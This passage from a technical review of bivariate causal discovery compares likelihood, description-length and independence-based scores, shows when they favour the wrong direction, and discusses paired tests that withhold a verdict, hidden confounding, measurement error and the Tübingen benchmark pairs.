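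None of these scores penalises overfitting, so the regression method has to prevent it. A Gaussian process can do this within the score. Friedman and Nachman (2000) treated the supposed cause as Gaussian and averaged the likelihood over all the curves that a Gaussian process allows. Apart from a constant, the part of the score for the effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{y}^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(K + \sigma^2 I),$$

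where **y** lists the observed effects, K contains the kernel similarities of the supposed causes, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is small if the curve fits well. The determinant is large if the process allows many different curves, so a flexible process has to earn its flexibility with a better fit. Mooij and colleagues show that this score is closely related to the Gaussian score, and it makes the same assumptions about the cause and the noise.

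A variant keeps the Gaussian noise but lets the cause follow a mixture of several Gaussians. Each component adds a penalty based on the length of the message needed to specify it. With 349 weather stations, the penalty for a second component of equal weight is about 5.2 nats, so adding that component improves the score only if it raises the log likelihood of the altitudes by more than that.

### Counting bits

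Message length brings back Kolmogorov complexity. If the distribution of the cause and the mechanism share no algorithmic information, then, up to a constant,

$$K(P_X) + K(P_{Y \mid X}) \le K(P_Y) + K(P_{X \mid Y}).$$

The true direction gives the shorter description. Kolmogorov complexity K is uncomputable, so description-length methods choose a code and count the bits it needs for the supposed cause, the fitted function and the residuals. Each code corresponds to a probability distribution, with shorter codewords for more probable values. These scores are therefore penalised likelihoods, and their codes contain assumptions about the noise.

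*Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026) works out those assumptions for several methods. Two of them, SLOPE and LCUBE, fit curves by least squares and encode the residuals as Gaussian. A third, bQCD, fits quantiles, which amounts to assuming asymmetric Laplace noise. It leaves out the bits needed to describe the model because both directions use the same number of quantiles. LCUBE adds ½ log₂ N bits for each parameter, or about 4.2 bits with 349 stations, so a fifth-degree polynomial has to save 17 bits on the residuals to beat a straight line.

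Their main complaint is about how existing methods encode the supposed cause. SLOPE encodes its values as if they were evenly spread, and LCUBE gives X and Y the same code length, so the term cancels. But the two models here have different predictors, and half of the inequality above concerns them, so the term can't be ignored as it can in ordinary regression, where every model has the same predictor. Brogueira and Figueiredo found that in four existing methods, the part of the score for the cause does hardly better than chance on real pairs.

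Their replacement comes from rate-distortion theory, which asks how many bits one needs to reproduce a value to within a given average squared error D. They set D = δ²/12, the error from rounding to bins of width δ, and take δ from a standard rule for histograms, twice the interquartile range divided by the cube root of N. The length is

$$L(X) = \frac{N\,d}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1}{D}.$$

Here d is the information dimension, the rate at which the entropy of the binned data grows as the bins shrink. They choose the function from a short list of curves, model the residuals as Gaussian, and use the same penalty per parameter as LCUBE.

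The dimension is 1 for any variable with a density and 0 for any discrete one, so in the ideal limit L(X) differs between two continuous variables only if their interquartile ranges differ. Any other difference in L(X) must come from rounding or from how rough the distributions look at the bin sizes a finite sample allows. Brogueira and Figueiredo report that the measure remains informative on real pairs with little rounding, so roughness may carry some causal information. They do not establish when the method is guaranteed to be right.

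It can also go wrong systematically. On simulated pairs with non-Gaussian multiplicative noise, the default version found the right direction only 6% of the time, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time. LCUBE also uses a Gaussian code for the residuals and got every pair right, so that code cannot be the whole explanation.

| Score | Assumed cause | Assumed noise | What limits complexity |
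|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy sum | Any | Any, additive | The regression method |
| Gaussian score | Gaussian | Gaussian, additive | The regression method |
| Linear likelihood ratio | Non-Gaussian, or a chosen density | Non-Gaussian, or a chosen density | The straight line |
| Gaussian-process marginal likelihood | Gaussian | Gaussian, additive | Averaging over curves |
| Message length with a mixture | Mixture of Gaussians | Gaussian, additive | Averaging over curves, and a charge per component |
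| LCUBE | Evenly spread | Gaussian | ½ log₂ N bits per parameter |
| Rate-distortion length | No named distribution | Gaussian | A short list of curves, and ½ log₂ N bits per parameter |

### How Gaussian scoring picks the wrong direction

With linear regression, assuming Gaussian noise does not favor the wrong direction, because both directions get the same score. Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2023), in *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery*, prove that a more flexible regression makes things worse. If the true model is linear and the regression can fit any curve, the Gaussian score for the wrong direction is always at least as good as for the right one, and it is strictly better whenever the mean of X given Y is not linear in Y.

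The proof for two variables is short. If both fits are straight lines, the two directions score equally. In the forward direction the conditional mean is a straight line, so a more flexible fit gains nothing. In the reverse direction the conditional mean is usually curved, so a flexible fit reduces the residual variance and the wrong direction scores better. The only exceptions are jointly Gaussian variables and a few other special cases.

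The uniform pair Y = X + E is one of those special cases, because the mean of X given Y is exactly Y/2. The pair Y = 3X + E is not. Its mean of X given Y rises with slope 1/3 while Y is between −2 and 2, and with slope 1/6 beyond that, where the limits of X narrow the range of values it can take. Fitting this bend instead of a straight line reduces the reverse residual variance from 0.0333 to 0.0309. The product of the two variances is then 7% smaller in the wrong direction than in the right one, the worst case for any slope with these uniform variables.

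Even seven per cent corresponds to 0.038 nats per observation, so with 1,000 pairs the likelihood favours the wrong direction by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁶. Skewed noise from a shifted chi-squared distribution produced larger errors than uniform noise. Allowing the spread to vary makes the results worse still, because it also makes the reverse model more flexible. The likelihood then favours the wrong direction even for the pair with slope 1, by the 0.153 nats in the table.

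The score can still identify the right direction when the function is strongly nonlinear. If X is symmetric around zero and f is an even function, such as X², then Y carries no information about the sign of X, and regressing X on Y has no predictive value. For Y = X² + E with a standard normal cause and noise of variance 1, the product of variances is 1 in the right direction and 3 in the wrong one, whatever the shape of the noise. Mild curvature does not prevent errors in this way. In one family that Schultheiss and Bühlmann examined, with a Gaussian cause, fairly strong uniform noise and an effect proportional to a power of X, the score was furthest wrong at a power of about 1.3, rather than at 1, where the function is a straight line.

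They found both outcomes in two of the Tübingen pairs, a collection of real data sets whose causal direction researchers take as known. Temperature is the effect in both. In the first pair, the cause is the day of the year, from April to September. Temperature rises and then falls, and the product of variances is 48% larger in the wrong direction, so the score is right even though the days are evenly spread rather than Gaussian. In the second, the cause is the intensity of sunlight. The relation is nearly straight, and the product is 9% smaller in the wrong direction, so the score is wrong. The score also fails on the first pair when the data are restricted to the first half of the year, when temperature mostly rises.

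For both pairs, an independence test rejected the additive noise model in both directions. Choosing the direction with the weaker dependence still gave the right answer each time. But these are only two pairs, and this method isn't guaranteed to find the right direction when neither model fits.

### Likelihood against independence when the spread varies

Sun and Schulte (2023), in *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models*, compared the two ways of deciding using the same fitted models. They took two existing methods that fit location-scale models with neural networks by maximum likelihood, and let each choose the direction either by the likelihood or by the HSIC between the residuals and the supposed cause. Both methods assumed Gaussian noise. The first experiment used ten simulated data sets of 10,000 pairs for each setting.

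With Gaussian noise, both criteria gave the correct direction every time. With uniform noise, the likelihood was right for six or seven data sets out of ten when the noise was weak or moderate, and for one out of ten when it was strong. HSIC was right for all ten at every noise level except the lowest, where it was right for nine with one fitting method and seven with the other. Even with only ten data sets, the difference between one and ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

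According to Sun and Schulte, the failures occur only when two conditions hold together. The assumed noise distribution has the wrong shape, and, after standardising, the average variance of the effect Y given the cause X is larger than that of X given Y. They call such conditional variances misleading because the likelihood is higher when predictions are more precise, and here X can be predicted from Y more precisely than Y from X. Misleading variances did no harm when the noise was Gaussian. About 40% of the Tübingen pairs have them.

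A larger experiment covered 336 combinations of mechanism, noise, sample size and network settings, all with noise whose shape differed from what the likelihood assumed. The likelihood chose the correct direction less than half the time in 289 combinations, including 110 in which it was always wrong. Its accuracy often fell as the sample grew. HSIC was right less than half the time in only 6 combinations. Most of these simulations had misleading variances, so the counts show how badly the likelihood can fail, not how often it would fail in practice.

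Assuming the wrong noise distribution still leaves the residuals independent of X when the model is fitted in the causal direction. At a fixed x, the effect is Y = f(x) + s(x)·E, where E is the noise. Suppose the assumed family, fitted to E alone, would estimate its centre as a and its spread as b. Fitted to Y at that x, it estimates the centre as f(x) + a·s(x) and the spread as b·s(x). The residual is then (E − a)/b, which is independent of X because E is. Sun and Schulte prove this for the conditional mean and standard deviation. The likelihood is still affected, because it evaluates these residuals under the wrong density.

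The argument assumes that the functions are flexible enough to match every x separately and that there is enough data to estimate them. With 500 pairs and noise of the right shape, the likelihood did better than HSIC in 49 of 84 settings, but this advantage had mostly disappeared at 5,000 pairs. Small networks and short training also hurt HSIC more than the likelihood. Immer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own experiments, recommending the likelihood if Gaussian noise is plausible and an independence test if it is not.

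Klippert and Marx (2026), in *Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models*, show that skewed noise can cause both criteria to fail. In one of their simulated pairs, a Gaussian fit estimated the spread badly at small values of the cause. The residuals then depended on the cause, so the independence test gave the wrong direction. Another approach assumes symmetric noise and treats skewness as a sign of the wrong direction. It fails when the true noise is skewed, because skewness then no longer distinguishes the two directions.

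Their method, SKEWD, replaces the Gaussian by the skew-normal density

$$p(z) = 2\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(\lambda z),$$

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. A positive λ skews the noise to the right, a negative one to the left, and λ = 0 gives back the Gaussian. Smooth curves describe the centre and the spread, and the likelihood includes a penalty for roughness in each. Fitting is awkward because the likelihood has many local peaks and may have no finite maximum without a penalty. SKEWD therefore starts with a random search and refines the best result step by step. It can then choose the direction by likelihood or by independence.

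In Klippert and Marx's experiments, SKEWD was the most reliable method under strong skewness and otherwise about as good as the best alternatives. But its one extra parameter cannot fit every noise distribution. The skewness of a skew-normal variable cannot exceed about 1, while that of an exponential variable is 2, and uniform noise is symmetric but not normal. Klippert and Marx considered estimating the whole noise distribution from the data, but existing methods that do this performed poorly on their skewed data.

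### Models that fit both ways

All of these scores rely on a class of models that fits in one direction only. Dhir and colleagues instead accept classes that fit both ways and compare *marginal* likelihoods, which average the likelihood over a prior distribution for everything unknown. For X causing Y this is

$$p(\text{data} \mid X \to Y) = \int p(\mathbf{x} \mid \varphi)\,\pi(\varphi)\,d\varphi \;\int p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, \theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

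where φ describes the distribution of the cause and θ the mechanism. The causal assumption is that their priors are independent: learning how altitudes are distributed should not change anybody's beliefs about how altitude affects temperature. Dhir and colleagues prove that the two directions can have the same marginal likelihood for every data set only if each prior remains independent when one rewrites it in terms of the other direction. Usually it does not, and then some data sets favour one direction.

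The table on exercise and sleep is a small case that one can calculate by hand. Both directions fit it perfectly. Give the share of people who exercise, and the share of good sleepers in each group, independent uniform priors between 0 and 1, and do the same in reverse. Almost everything cancels, and the ratio of the marginal likelihoods is

$$\frac{p(\text{data} \mid X \to Y)}{p(\text{data} \mid Y \to X)} = \frac{401 \times 601}{501 \times 501} = 0.96.$$

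The data favour sleep as the cause of exercise, by 1.04 to 1. This figure comes from the totals, which are 400 good sleepers, 600 bad sleepers and 500 people in each exercise group. For large samples the ratio approaches P(Y = 1)P(Y = 0) divided by P(X = 1)P(X = 0). These priors therefore always favour the more lopsided variable as the cause.

Surveying a million people with the same proportions would leave the ratio at 0.96, and this is the guarantee that Dhir and colleagues give up. In an identifiable class the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample grows. In their approach, with equal prior odds for the two directions, it is

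$$P(\text{error}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of data sets that the two models generate. It is 1 if no data set could come from both and 0 if the models generate the same data sets equally often. For the two-by-two table with uniform priors, the error probability with unlimited data is 2 log 2 − 1, or 39%, even if nature draws its tables from exactly these priors.

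The error probability can be much lower with continuous variables. Dhir and colleagues use a Gaussian process that takes both the cause and a hidden Gaussian variable as inputs, so the noise can change the effect's spread and shape in almost any way. They drew 100 data sets of 1,000 pairs from this model and estimated an error probability of about 0. It is this low because the smooth random functions in the samples often turn back on themselves, so that several separate values of the cause go with one value of the effect, while the reverse is less common.

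This error rate applies to data from the model's own prior. Dhir and colleagues show that for other data, the error rate changes by at most half the sum of two total variation distances. Each is the distance, for one causal direction, between the true distribution of data sets and the model's. The bound is small if the prior is nearly right. But if the prior doesn't cover the true mechanisms, both distances can approach 1 as the data sets grow, and the bound then permits any error rate. Their program also only approximates the marginal likelihood, which adds further error.

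In the sleep table, a slightly different prior for how many people exercise, or sleep well, reverses which direction the data favour. Replacing the uniform prior for the cause with one proportional to p(1 − p), which mildly favours even splits, makes the two directions tie exactly. With a prior proportional to p²(1 − p)², the data favour exercise as the cause by 1.04 to 1.

Linear Gaussian pairs behave the same way. The normal-Wishart family of priors is independent in both directions and always produces a tie. With any other independent prior on the raw data, the marginal likelihood can be higher for one direction, but the difference comes from beliefs about the variances and so depends on the units. Dhir and colleagues therefore recommend standardising the data and using the same prior in both directions. For a linear Gaussian pair this again gives a tie, which is correct when neither the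 data nor the prior contains information about the direction.

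## When to withhold an answer

Comparing two HSIC values or two likelihoods always produces a direction, even when both models fit or neither does. Testing each model against a threshold gives no direction in those two cases, and which of the two occurred is a clue to what went wrong.

### The four possible outcomes

Prakash and colleagues test the model from X to Y and the model from Y to X separately, and interpret the two results together:

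| | Model from Y to X passes | Model from Y to X fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model from X to Y passes** | No direction: too little data, or a pair that fits both ways | X causes Y |
| **Model from X to Y fails** | Y causes X | No direction: wrong model class, or a violated assumption |

If both models pass, more data may reveal the direction, unless the two fit equally well at any sample size, as in the linear Gaussian case. If both fail, more data will only make the failures clearer, and the analyst needs a different class of models or different measurements.

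The conclusion can depend on the significance level. For the weather stations, the model with altitude as the cause had a p-value of 0.017. At the 1% level, the test rejects only the reverse model, which favors altitude as the cause, but at the 2% level it rejects both models and identifies no direction. Analysts should therefore choose the level before they see the p-values.

This procedure limits how often an analyst names the wrong cause. Suppose X causes Y and the forward model is correct. To name Y as the cause, an analyst has to reject the forward model, and a valid test at the 5% level rejects a correct model at most 5% of the time. The limit also holds for ties, and running two tests does not weaken it, because only one of the models describes the true direction. But the limit applies only if the true mechanism belongs to the chosen class. Otherwise, the test may reject the true direction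 and fail to reject the wrong one.

### What it costs to insist on an answer

Prakash and colleagues compared these paired tests with DirectLiNGAM, which fits a straight line each way and picks the direction with the smaller HSIC. They used Sen and Sen's joint test of linearity and independence for the paired tests. They simulated 100 data sets of 3,000 pairs for each setting, always with X as the cause.

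In one series, the noise was clearly non-Gaussian and the relation became more curved. Y followed a power of the distance between X and a fixed point, with an exponent of 1 (a straight line), 1.5 or 3. In the other, the relation was a straight line and X was Gaussian, and the noise came from a mixture of three Gaussians, a nearly Gaussian mixture of two, or a single Gaussian.

| Simulated pairs | Paired tests: right / wrong / no direction | DirectLiNGAM: right / wrong | Average bootstrap support for the right direction |
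|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.6% |
| Exponent 1.5 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% |
| Exponent 3 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% |
| Straight line, clearly non-Gaussian noise | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.1% |
| Straight line, mildly non-Gaussian noise | 70% / 0% / 30% | 96% / 4% | 95.2% |
| Straight line, Gaussian noise | 0% / 0% / 100% | 45% / 55% | 42.9% |

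The last column gives the share of bootstrap samples (new samples drawn from the data with replacement) in which DirectLiNGAM chose the right direction.

With an exponent of 1.5, DirectLiNGAM was wrong in all 100 data sets, and every bootstrap sample gave the same wrong answer. The paired tests rejected both straight-line models every time. With Gaussian data, DirectLiNGAM was right about half the time, while the paired tests rejected neither model. In further simulations with 20 to 1,500 pairs, when the relation was curved, DirectLiNGAM chose the wrong direction more often as the sample size increased.

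When the noise was mildly non-Gaussian, the paired tests avoided 4 wrong answers per 100 data sets but gave up 26 correct ones. If giving no answer has zero value, the paired tests come out ahead only when a wrong answer does more than 6.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A geneticist choosing which of many genes to knock out next might reasonably prefer DirectLiNGAM here, because the experiment will expose mistakes, but a health ministry planning an exercise campaign probably would not.

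Prakash and colleagues also tried a post-nonlinear model with a logarithm as the inner function and the hyperbolic tangent as the outer one. The paired tests were right every time if the analyst specified both functions correctly, and gave no direction if the analyst wrongly assumed that either or both were linear. This is encouraging, but with real data the outer function is usually unknown. If it is known, the analyst can invert it and test an ordinary additive noise model, to which Sen and Sen's theory can apply. Prakash and colleagues know of no test designed for post-nonlinear models, and without one an analyst cannot be sure that a 5% threshold limits false rejections to 5%.

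The real examples are three of the Tübingen pairs, chosen because their scatter plots look roughly straight. Two come from a ball rolling down a track, where its initial speed affects its speed further along. DirectLiNGAM got the direction wrong for both, with 61% bootstrap support each time. With 94 runs on the first track, the paired tests found the right direction. They found it again in 62% of bootstrap samples, and both models failed in 29%. With 202 runs on a track with a shorter acceleration zone, neither model failed.

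The third pair contains 365 daily values of temperature and ozone, with temperature as the accepted cause. DirectLiNGAM returned ozone as the cause, with 52% bootstrap support, and the paired tests rejected both directions. *Goodness-of-fit tests for linear non-Gaussian structural equation models* (Schkoda and Drton, 2023) separately found a linear model tenable for this pair once it included an unobserved common cause. Sunlight is an obvious candidate because it warms the air and drives the reactions that form ozone.

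### Why a stable answer can be wrong

The bootstrap measures how much an answer would vary from sample to sample. Let D be the true difference in dependence between the two directions, and σ/√n the typical error of its estimate from n pairs. The share of bootstrap samples that favour the direction with less dependence is then roughly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,|D|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If |D|/σ is 0.05, the share is about 69% with 100 pairs and 99.7% with 3,000. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the favoured direction is the causal one. A bathroom scale that adds three kilograms also gives very stable readings. As Schkoda and Drton put it, the bootstrap "fails to penalize systematic errors".

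Even when the two directions are tied, a single data set can show strong support for one of them. The 42.9% for Gaussian data is an average over 100 data sets, but an analyst has only one. When D is zero, the share varies between data sets and, under the same approximation, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One data set in five would then show at least 90% support for one direction or the other.

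In real data, too, a method can have high bootstrap support for the wrong direction. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva applied DirectLiNGAM to 100 of the Tübingen pairs in *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026). It chose a direction with at least 90% bootstrap support for 57 pairs, and was wrong on 28 of them. Among the roughly linear pairs, 17 had that much support, and it was wrong on 3.

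They propose a method that is less sensitive to a slightly wrong model. For each direction they compute

$$I = \frac{\hat\theta - c}{\hat\sigma},$$

where θ̂ is the HSIC between the supposed cause and the residuals, c is the value at which the test would reject, and σ̂ is the sampling error of θ̂. The method selects the direction with the smaller I. If the true relation is slightly curved and the analyst fits straight lines, the model in the true direction is wrong only about the shape. The reverse model is wrong about the shape and also lacks independent noise, so they assume that it will be easier to reject.

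In simulations with 3,000 pairs, the new method worked well for slight curves. It was right every time up to an exponent of 1.3, 88% of the time at 1.4 and 57% at 1.5, whereas DirectLiNGAM was always right at 1.2 and always wrong from 1.25 upwards. With 9,000 pairs, the new method's accuracy at 1.5 rose to 65%. At an exponent of 3 the assumption fails, and the method was always wrong. Prakash and colleagues reply that such a strong curve is easy to see in a scatter plot, which is fair for a cubic curve but may not hold for every failure of the assumption.

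The method practically always returns a direction, together with the share of bootstrap samples that support it. On the Tübingen pairs, this share was a better guide than DirectLiNGAM's: when it was at least 90%, the answer was wrong for 6 of 27 pairs, and for none of the 12 roughly linear ones. It favoured the right direction for the first ball track with 99% support and for ozone with 63%. (The two papers name different Swiss stations for the ozone data, so the samples may not be the same.)

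The paired tests could also give the wrong direction when the exponent is 3, because the true direction is then easier to reject than the false one. With 3,000 pairs, the tests rejected both models, but a smaller sample may provide only enough data to reject the true one.

### Confidence sets and tests of the whole class

An analyst can also report every direction that the data do not rule out. Wang, Kolar and Drton (2023), in *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings*, do this for networks with additive noise by testing each possible causal order and keeping those that pass. If the model class is correct, a 95% confidence set contains the true order at least 95% of the time in large samples. With two variables, the set can contain one direction, both or neither. The guarantee still holds for linear Gaussian data, but the set will then usually contain both directions. An empty set means that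 the model class does not describe the data.

The confidence set of causal orders also affects the estimated size of an effect. Wang and colleagues analysed daily stock returns for 12 industries. DirectLiNGAM gives a single order with manufacturing ahead of chemicals, which implies that chemicals have no effect on manufacturing. But the confidence set contained roughly 10,600 of the 479 million possible orders. Accounting for all of them gives a 90% confidence set for that effect consisting of zero, 0.27 to 0.41, and 0.98 to 1.09. When the direction between two variables is undecided, an honest estimate of the effect of X on Y likewise includes both zero and values near the regression slope.

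For linear models, Wang and colleagues multiply the residuals by several nonlinear functions of the supposed cause and check whether the averages are too far from zero, using a bootstrap threshold that allows for the estimated slope. The test is fast enough to check many causal orders, but it misses some dependence that HSIC would detect. For the uniform pair Y = X + E, the mean of X given Y is exactly Y/2, so the reverse residual is uncorrelated with every function of Y. The test would therefore keep both directions at nearly any sample size, although the linear model identifies the right one.

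Schkoda and Drton test the class of linear models without considering the direction. If a linear model without a common cause holds, X and Y are both weighted sums of the same two independent sources. With means subtracted, their second and third moments must then satisfy

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[X^2] & \mathbb{E}[XY] & \mathbb{E}[Y^2]\\ \mathbb{E}[X^3] & \mathbb{E}[X^2Y] & \mathbb{E}[XY^2]\\ \mathbb{E}[X^2Y] & \mathbb{E}[XY^2] & \mathbb{E}[Y^3] \end{pmatrix} = 0.$$

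If a source enters X with weight a and Y with weight b, it adds a multiple of (a², ab, b²) to each row. With two sources, all three rows are combinations of the same two vectors, so the determinant is zero. A third source, such as a common cause, usually makes it non-zero. Schkoda and Drton also derive a condition for linear models with one common cause. For two variables, this condition requires moments of the third to fifth order. They use the tests to sort the Tübingen pairs into those where a linear model is tenable, those where a linear model with one common cause is tenable, and those that probably need a nonlinear method.

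This determinant cannot detect every violation. If the points are symmetric about their centre, all third moments are zero, and so is the determinant. This happens for the nonlinear model Y = X³ + E when X and E are symmetric.

### What a limit on errors can guarantee

If a method always names a direction, no sample size chosen in advance can guarantee that it will be reliable, even when the linear non-Gaussian model is exactly right. For any sample size, some non-Gaussian distributions are so close to Gaussian that samples from a model with X as the cause look practically the same as samples from one with Y as the cause. A method that has to choose will be wrong about half the time or more for at least one of these two models. A larger sample helps to distinguish them, but other models are even closer to Gaussian and need a larger sample still.

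A method that is allowed to answer "no direction" can limit its wrong answers to 5% while its chance of a correct answer grows with the sample, although nobody can say beforehand how large a sample it will need. Genin and Mayo-Wilson study guarantees of this kind in papers from 2020 and 2024. According to Prakash and colleagues' summary of their results, there may be no method with a known error rate at a known sample size under common assumptions. The direction may still be "decidable", or at least "progressively solvable", if a method can withhold an answer or retract an earlier one as data accumulate.

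These guarantees all assume that the model class is right. We still need to know which violations of that assumption cause a visible failure and which produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Common causes and missing steps

Let a hidden variable L affect X and Y, which do not affect each other:

$$X = L + N_1, \qquad Y = L + N_2,$$

where L, N₁ and N₂ are independent and have variance 1. The least-squares line for predicting Y from X has slope 1/2, and its residual is

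$$Y - \tfrac{1}{2}X = \tfrac{1}{2}(L - N_1) + N_2.$$

Both X and the residual contain L and N₁. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, X and the residual can be independent only if L and N₁ are Gaussian. If all three sources are uniform, both linear models are therefore wrong, and this can be detected with a large enough sample.

But if L and N₁ are Gaussian and only N₂ is uniform, the residual is independent of X. The data then fit a linear model from X to Y perfectly, and no linear model fits in reverse. The paired tests will favor X as the cause of Y, and more data will only strengthen that result, although setting X would not change Y. If N₁ is the uniform source instead, the tests will favor Y as the cause of X. Schkoda and Drton's test cannot detect the common cause in either case, because the data have exactly the distribution of a linear model without one.

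A missing intermediate variable is usually easier to notice. *When Additive Noise Meets Unobserved Mediators* (Meier, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) studies chains in which every step has additive noise but only the two ends, X and Y, are observed. It finds that the relation between X and Y no longer has additive noise exactly when Y depends nonlinearly on at least one of the missing variables. If only the first step is nonlinear, as in Z = f(X) + E₁ and Y = 2Z + E₂ with Z missing, then Y = 2f(X) + (2E₁ + E₂), and the combined noise is still independent of X.

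In the earlier chain, where Z = X + E₁ and Y = Z² + E₂, a test with enough data will reject the additive noise model from X to Y even though X is the cause. The reverse model will normally fail too, so the method accepts neither direction.

Meier and colleagues propose a method for such chains. They add random noise to one variable and train a neural network to recover that noise with the help of the other variable. They do this both ways, and choose X as the cause if the estimated noise depends less on X when the noise was added to Y than it depends on Y when the noise was added to X. They prove that this works with unlimited data when there is no harmful missing step, but only conjecture that it works when there is one.

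### Measurement error, selection, feedback and rounding

In a linear or additive noise model, errors in measuring the cause are more dangerous than errors in measuring the effect, which become part of the noise. Suppose that Y = X + E but the recorded cause is W = X + M, where M is an independent measurement error. The true X is now a common cause of W and Y, so the algebra of the hidden variable L applies. If X and M are Gaussian and E is not, the inferred direction is correct but the estimated slope is too small. If X is not Gaussian, and M and E both vary, the linear models in both directions are wrong.

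The worst case is a precise effect and a poor instrument for the cause. With almost no noise in Y, the recorded cause is practically

$$W = Y + M,$$

which is a linear model from Y to W with independent noise. If X and M are uniform, this is the familiar uniform pair with its roles exchanged, and about a hundred observations are enough to give quite clear evidence for the wrong direction. At the weather stations, a precise thermometer and a bad altimeter could therefore make temperature look like the cause, if temperature depended on altitude almost exactly. The residuals would not reveal the mistake, but measuring the altitudes twice might.

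Selection can also create a false direction. Suppose we take the Gaussian pair Y = X + E, which a linear model fits in both directions, and keep only the cases in which Y is positive. This does not change the distribution of X at any remaining value of Y, so X = Y/2 + E′ still holds, with E′ independent of Y. But Y is no longer Gaussian, so no linear model from X to Y fits. With enough data, the tests will wrongly identify Y as the cause. If we instead keep the cases with positive X, the tests will correctly identify X, but only because of how we chose the cases. A hospital that records only patients above a certain blood pressure could make blood pressure look like a cause in this way.

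Selecting data on a common effect can make two variables dependent even when neither affects the other. For example, the conditions of the battery and the starter are dependent among cars that will not start, because a fault in either can keep a car from starting. The model for either direction may fail to fit such data, but it is not guaranteed that both will.

Linear feedback leaves a more useful trace. Let

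$$X = aY + N_1, \qquad Y = bX + N_2,$$

with a and b both non-zero and ab different from 1. Solving the equations shows that X and Y are each a sum of N₁ and N₂. If either source is not Gaussian, neither linear model has independent residuals, so both will fail in a large enough sample. But there are still only two sources, and Schkoda and Drton's determinant is still zero. If both directions fail while the test of linearity passes, feedback is therefore worth considering, provided that the distributions are skewed enough for that test to mean something. If both sources are Gaussian, all the models pass, and feedback looks just like the linear Gaussian tie.

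Rounding matters when its steps are large compared with the noise. Suppose a station's temperature is within 0.1 degrees of its predicted value, but the observer records whole degrees. A prediction of 8.0 gives a residual of 0, and a prediction of 8.4 gives −0.4. The residuals follow a sawtooth pattern as the prediction rises, and this pattern will be detectable in a large sample. If the noise is several times larger than the rounding step, the pattern practically disappears.

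Rounding the cause is nearly harmless when the relation is a straight line, because the rounding error is almost independent of the recorded value. When the relation is a curve, rounding adds more noise where the curve is steeper.

### Very little or very much noise

In a linear model, both very weak and very strong noise make the two directions hard to distinguish. If the noise is weak, Y is nearly a copy of X, and the reverse residual is nearly a copy of the noise. If it is strong, Y is mostly noise, and the reverse residual is mostly X. In both cases the reverse residual is almost independent of Y.

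The evidence for direction weakens quickly as the standard deviations of the cause and the noise move apart. One measure of this evidence is the correlation between the square of Y and the square of the reverse residual. For uniform variables, it is −0.43 when the two standard deviations are equal, but only −0.029 when one is ten times the other. By this measure, the unequal case needs about 22,500 pairs to give evidence as clear as 100 pairs give in the equal case.

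*The Effect of Noise Level on Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models* (Kap, 2021) varied the noise from 0.01 to 100 times the cause's level. For each setting, Kap simulated 100 data sets of 1,000 pairs and chose the direction with the smaller dependence or entropy score. The table gives the range of these multiples over which HSIC, a dependence score, gave the right direction in about 90% or more of the data sets.

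| Cause and noise | Relation | All data used for both steps | 80% for regression, 20% for HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both uniform | Linear | 0.06 to 16 | 0.18 to 6 |
| Gaussian cause, Laplace noise | Linear | 0.13 to 8 | 0.38 to 2 |
| Both Gaussian | Cubic | 0.04 to 100 | 0.09 to 68 |
| Uniform cause, Gaussian noise | Cubic | 0.02 to 6 | 0.04 to 3 |

The cubic relation widened the range for every combination of distributions that Kap tried. With a uniform cause, though, it helped only when the noise was weak; when Kap used all the data for both steps, the upper limit was the same as for a straight line. The cubic results are probably optimistic for weak noise, because Kap fitted straight lines after a suitable transformation. An analyst who has to estimate an unknown curve from the data will make larger errors, and once these exceed the noise, the residuals consist mostly of fitting error.

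Kap then dropped the assumption that exactly one direction fits, and tested each direction at the 5% level on a fifth of the data. With uniform variables and a linear relationship, the success rate was above 80% only when the noise was between about half and twice the level of the cause. With a Gaussian cause and Laplace noise, it never exceeded 90%. Kap counted a test as a failure if it gave the wrong direction or no direction, so these rates do not measure how often the tests gave the wrong one.

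Weak evidence should normally rule out neither model, but a method that has to choose one can do worse than random guessing. With uniform variables and noise more than about 85 times as strong as the cause, a fast approximation to HSIC chose the correct direction less than 40% of the time.

### A checklist for reporting a verdict

1. Name the model class and the test level, say why the class is plausible for these measurements, and confirm that you chose both before seeing the result.
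2. Report the number of pairs and the p-value for each direction, and say whether the threshold allows for errors in the fitted curve.
3. If both models pass, report no direction. Say how close the data are to a known tie and how strong the noise is compared with the cause.
4. If both models fail, report no direction. Describe the pattern in the residuals and consider a missing step, a common cause or feedback.
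5. If one model passes, name the direction, then list the most plausible common causes, the accuracy with which each variable was measured, and any rule that decided which cases entered the data.
6. If you use the bootstrap, report how often each of the four outcomes occurred, and describe the result as stability and not as the probability of being right.
7. Say which further measurement or experiment would be most likely to overturn the verdict.

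## How often the methods are right

A theorem can show that a method finds the direction when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for quantities that people measure. Learning that requires testing the methods on real pairs of variables whose causal direction is known. Almost every such test uses the CauseEffectPairs collection, usually called the Tübingen pairs.

### The Tübingen pairs

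The collection began as eight pairs for a competition at a 2008 workshop. Mooij and colleagues enlarged it to 100 pairs from 37 datasets, and by December 2025 Brogueira and Figueiredo counted 108. The compilers looked for numerical variables, at least a few hundred cases, a substantial causal effect, and a direction that was known or obvious from the meaning of the variables. (They were not strict about the number of cases. One pair has only 163 countries.)

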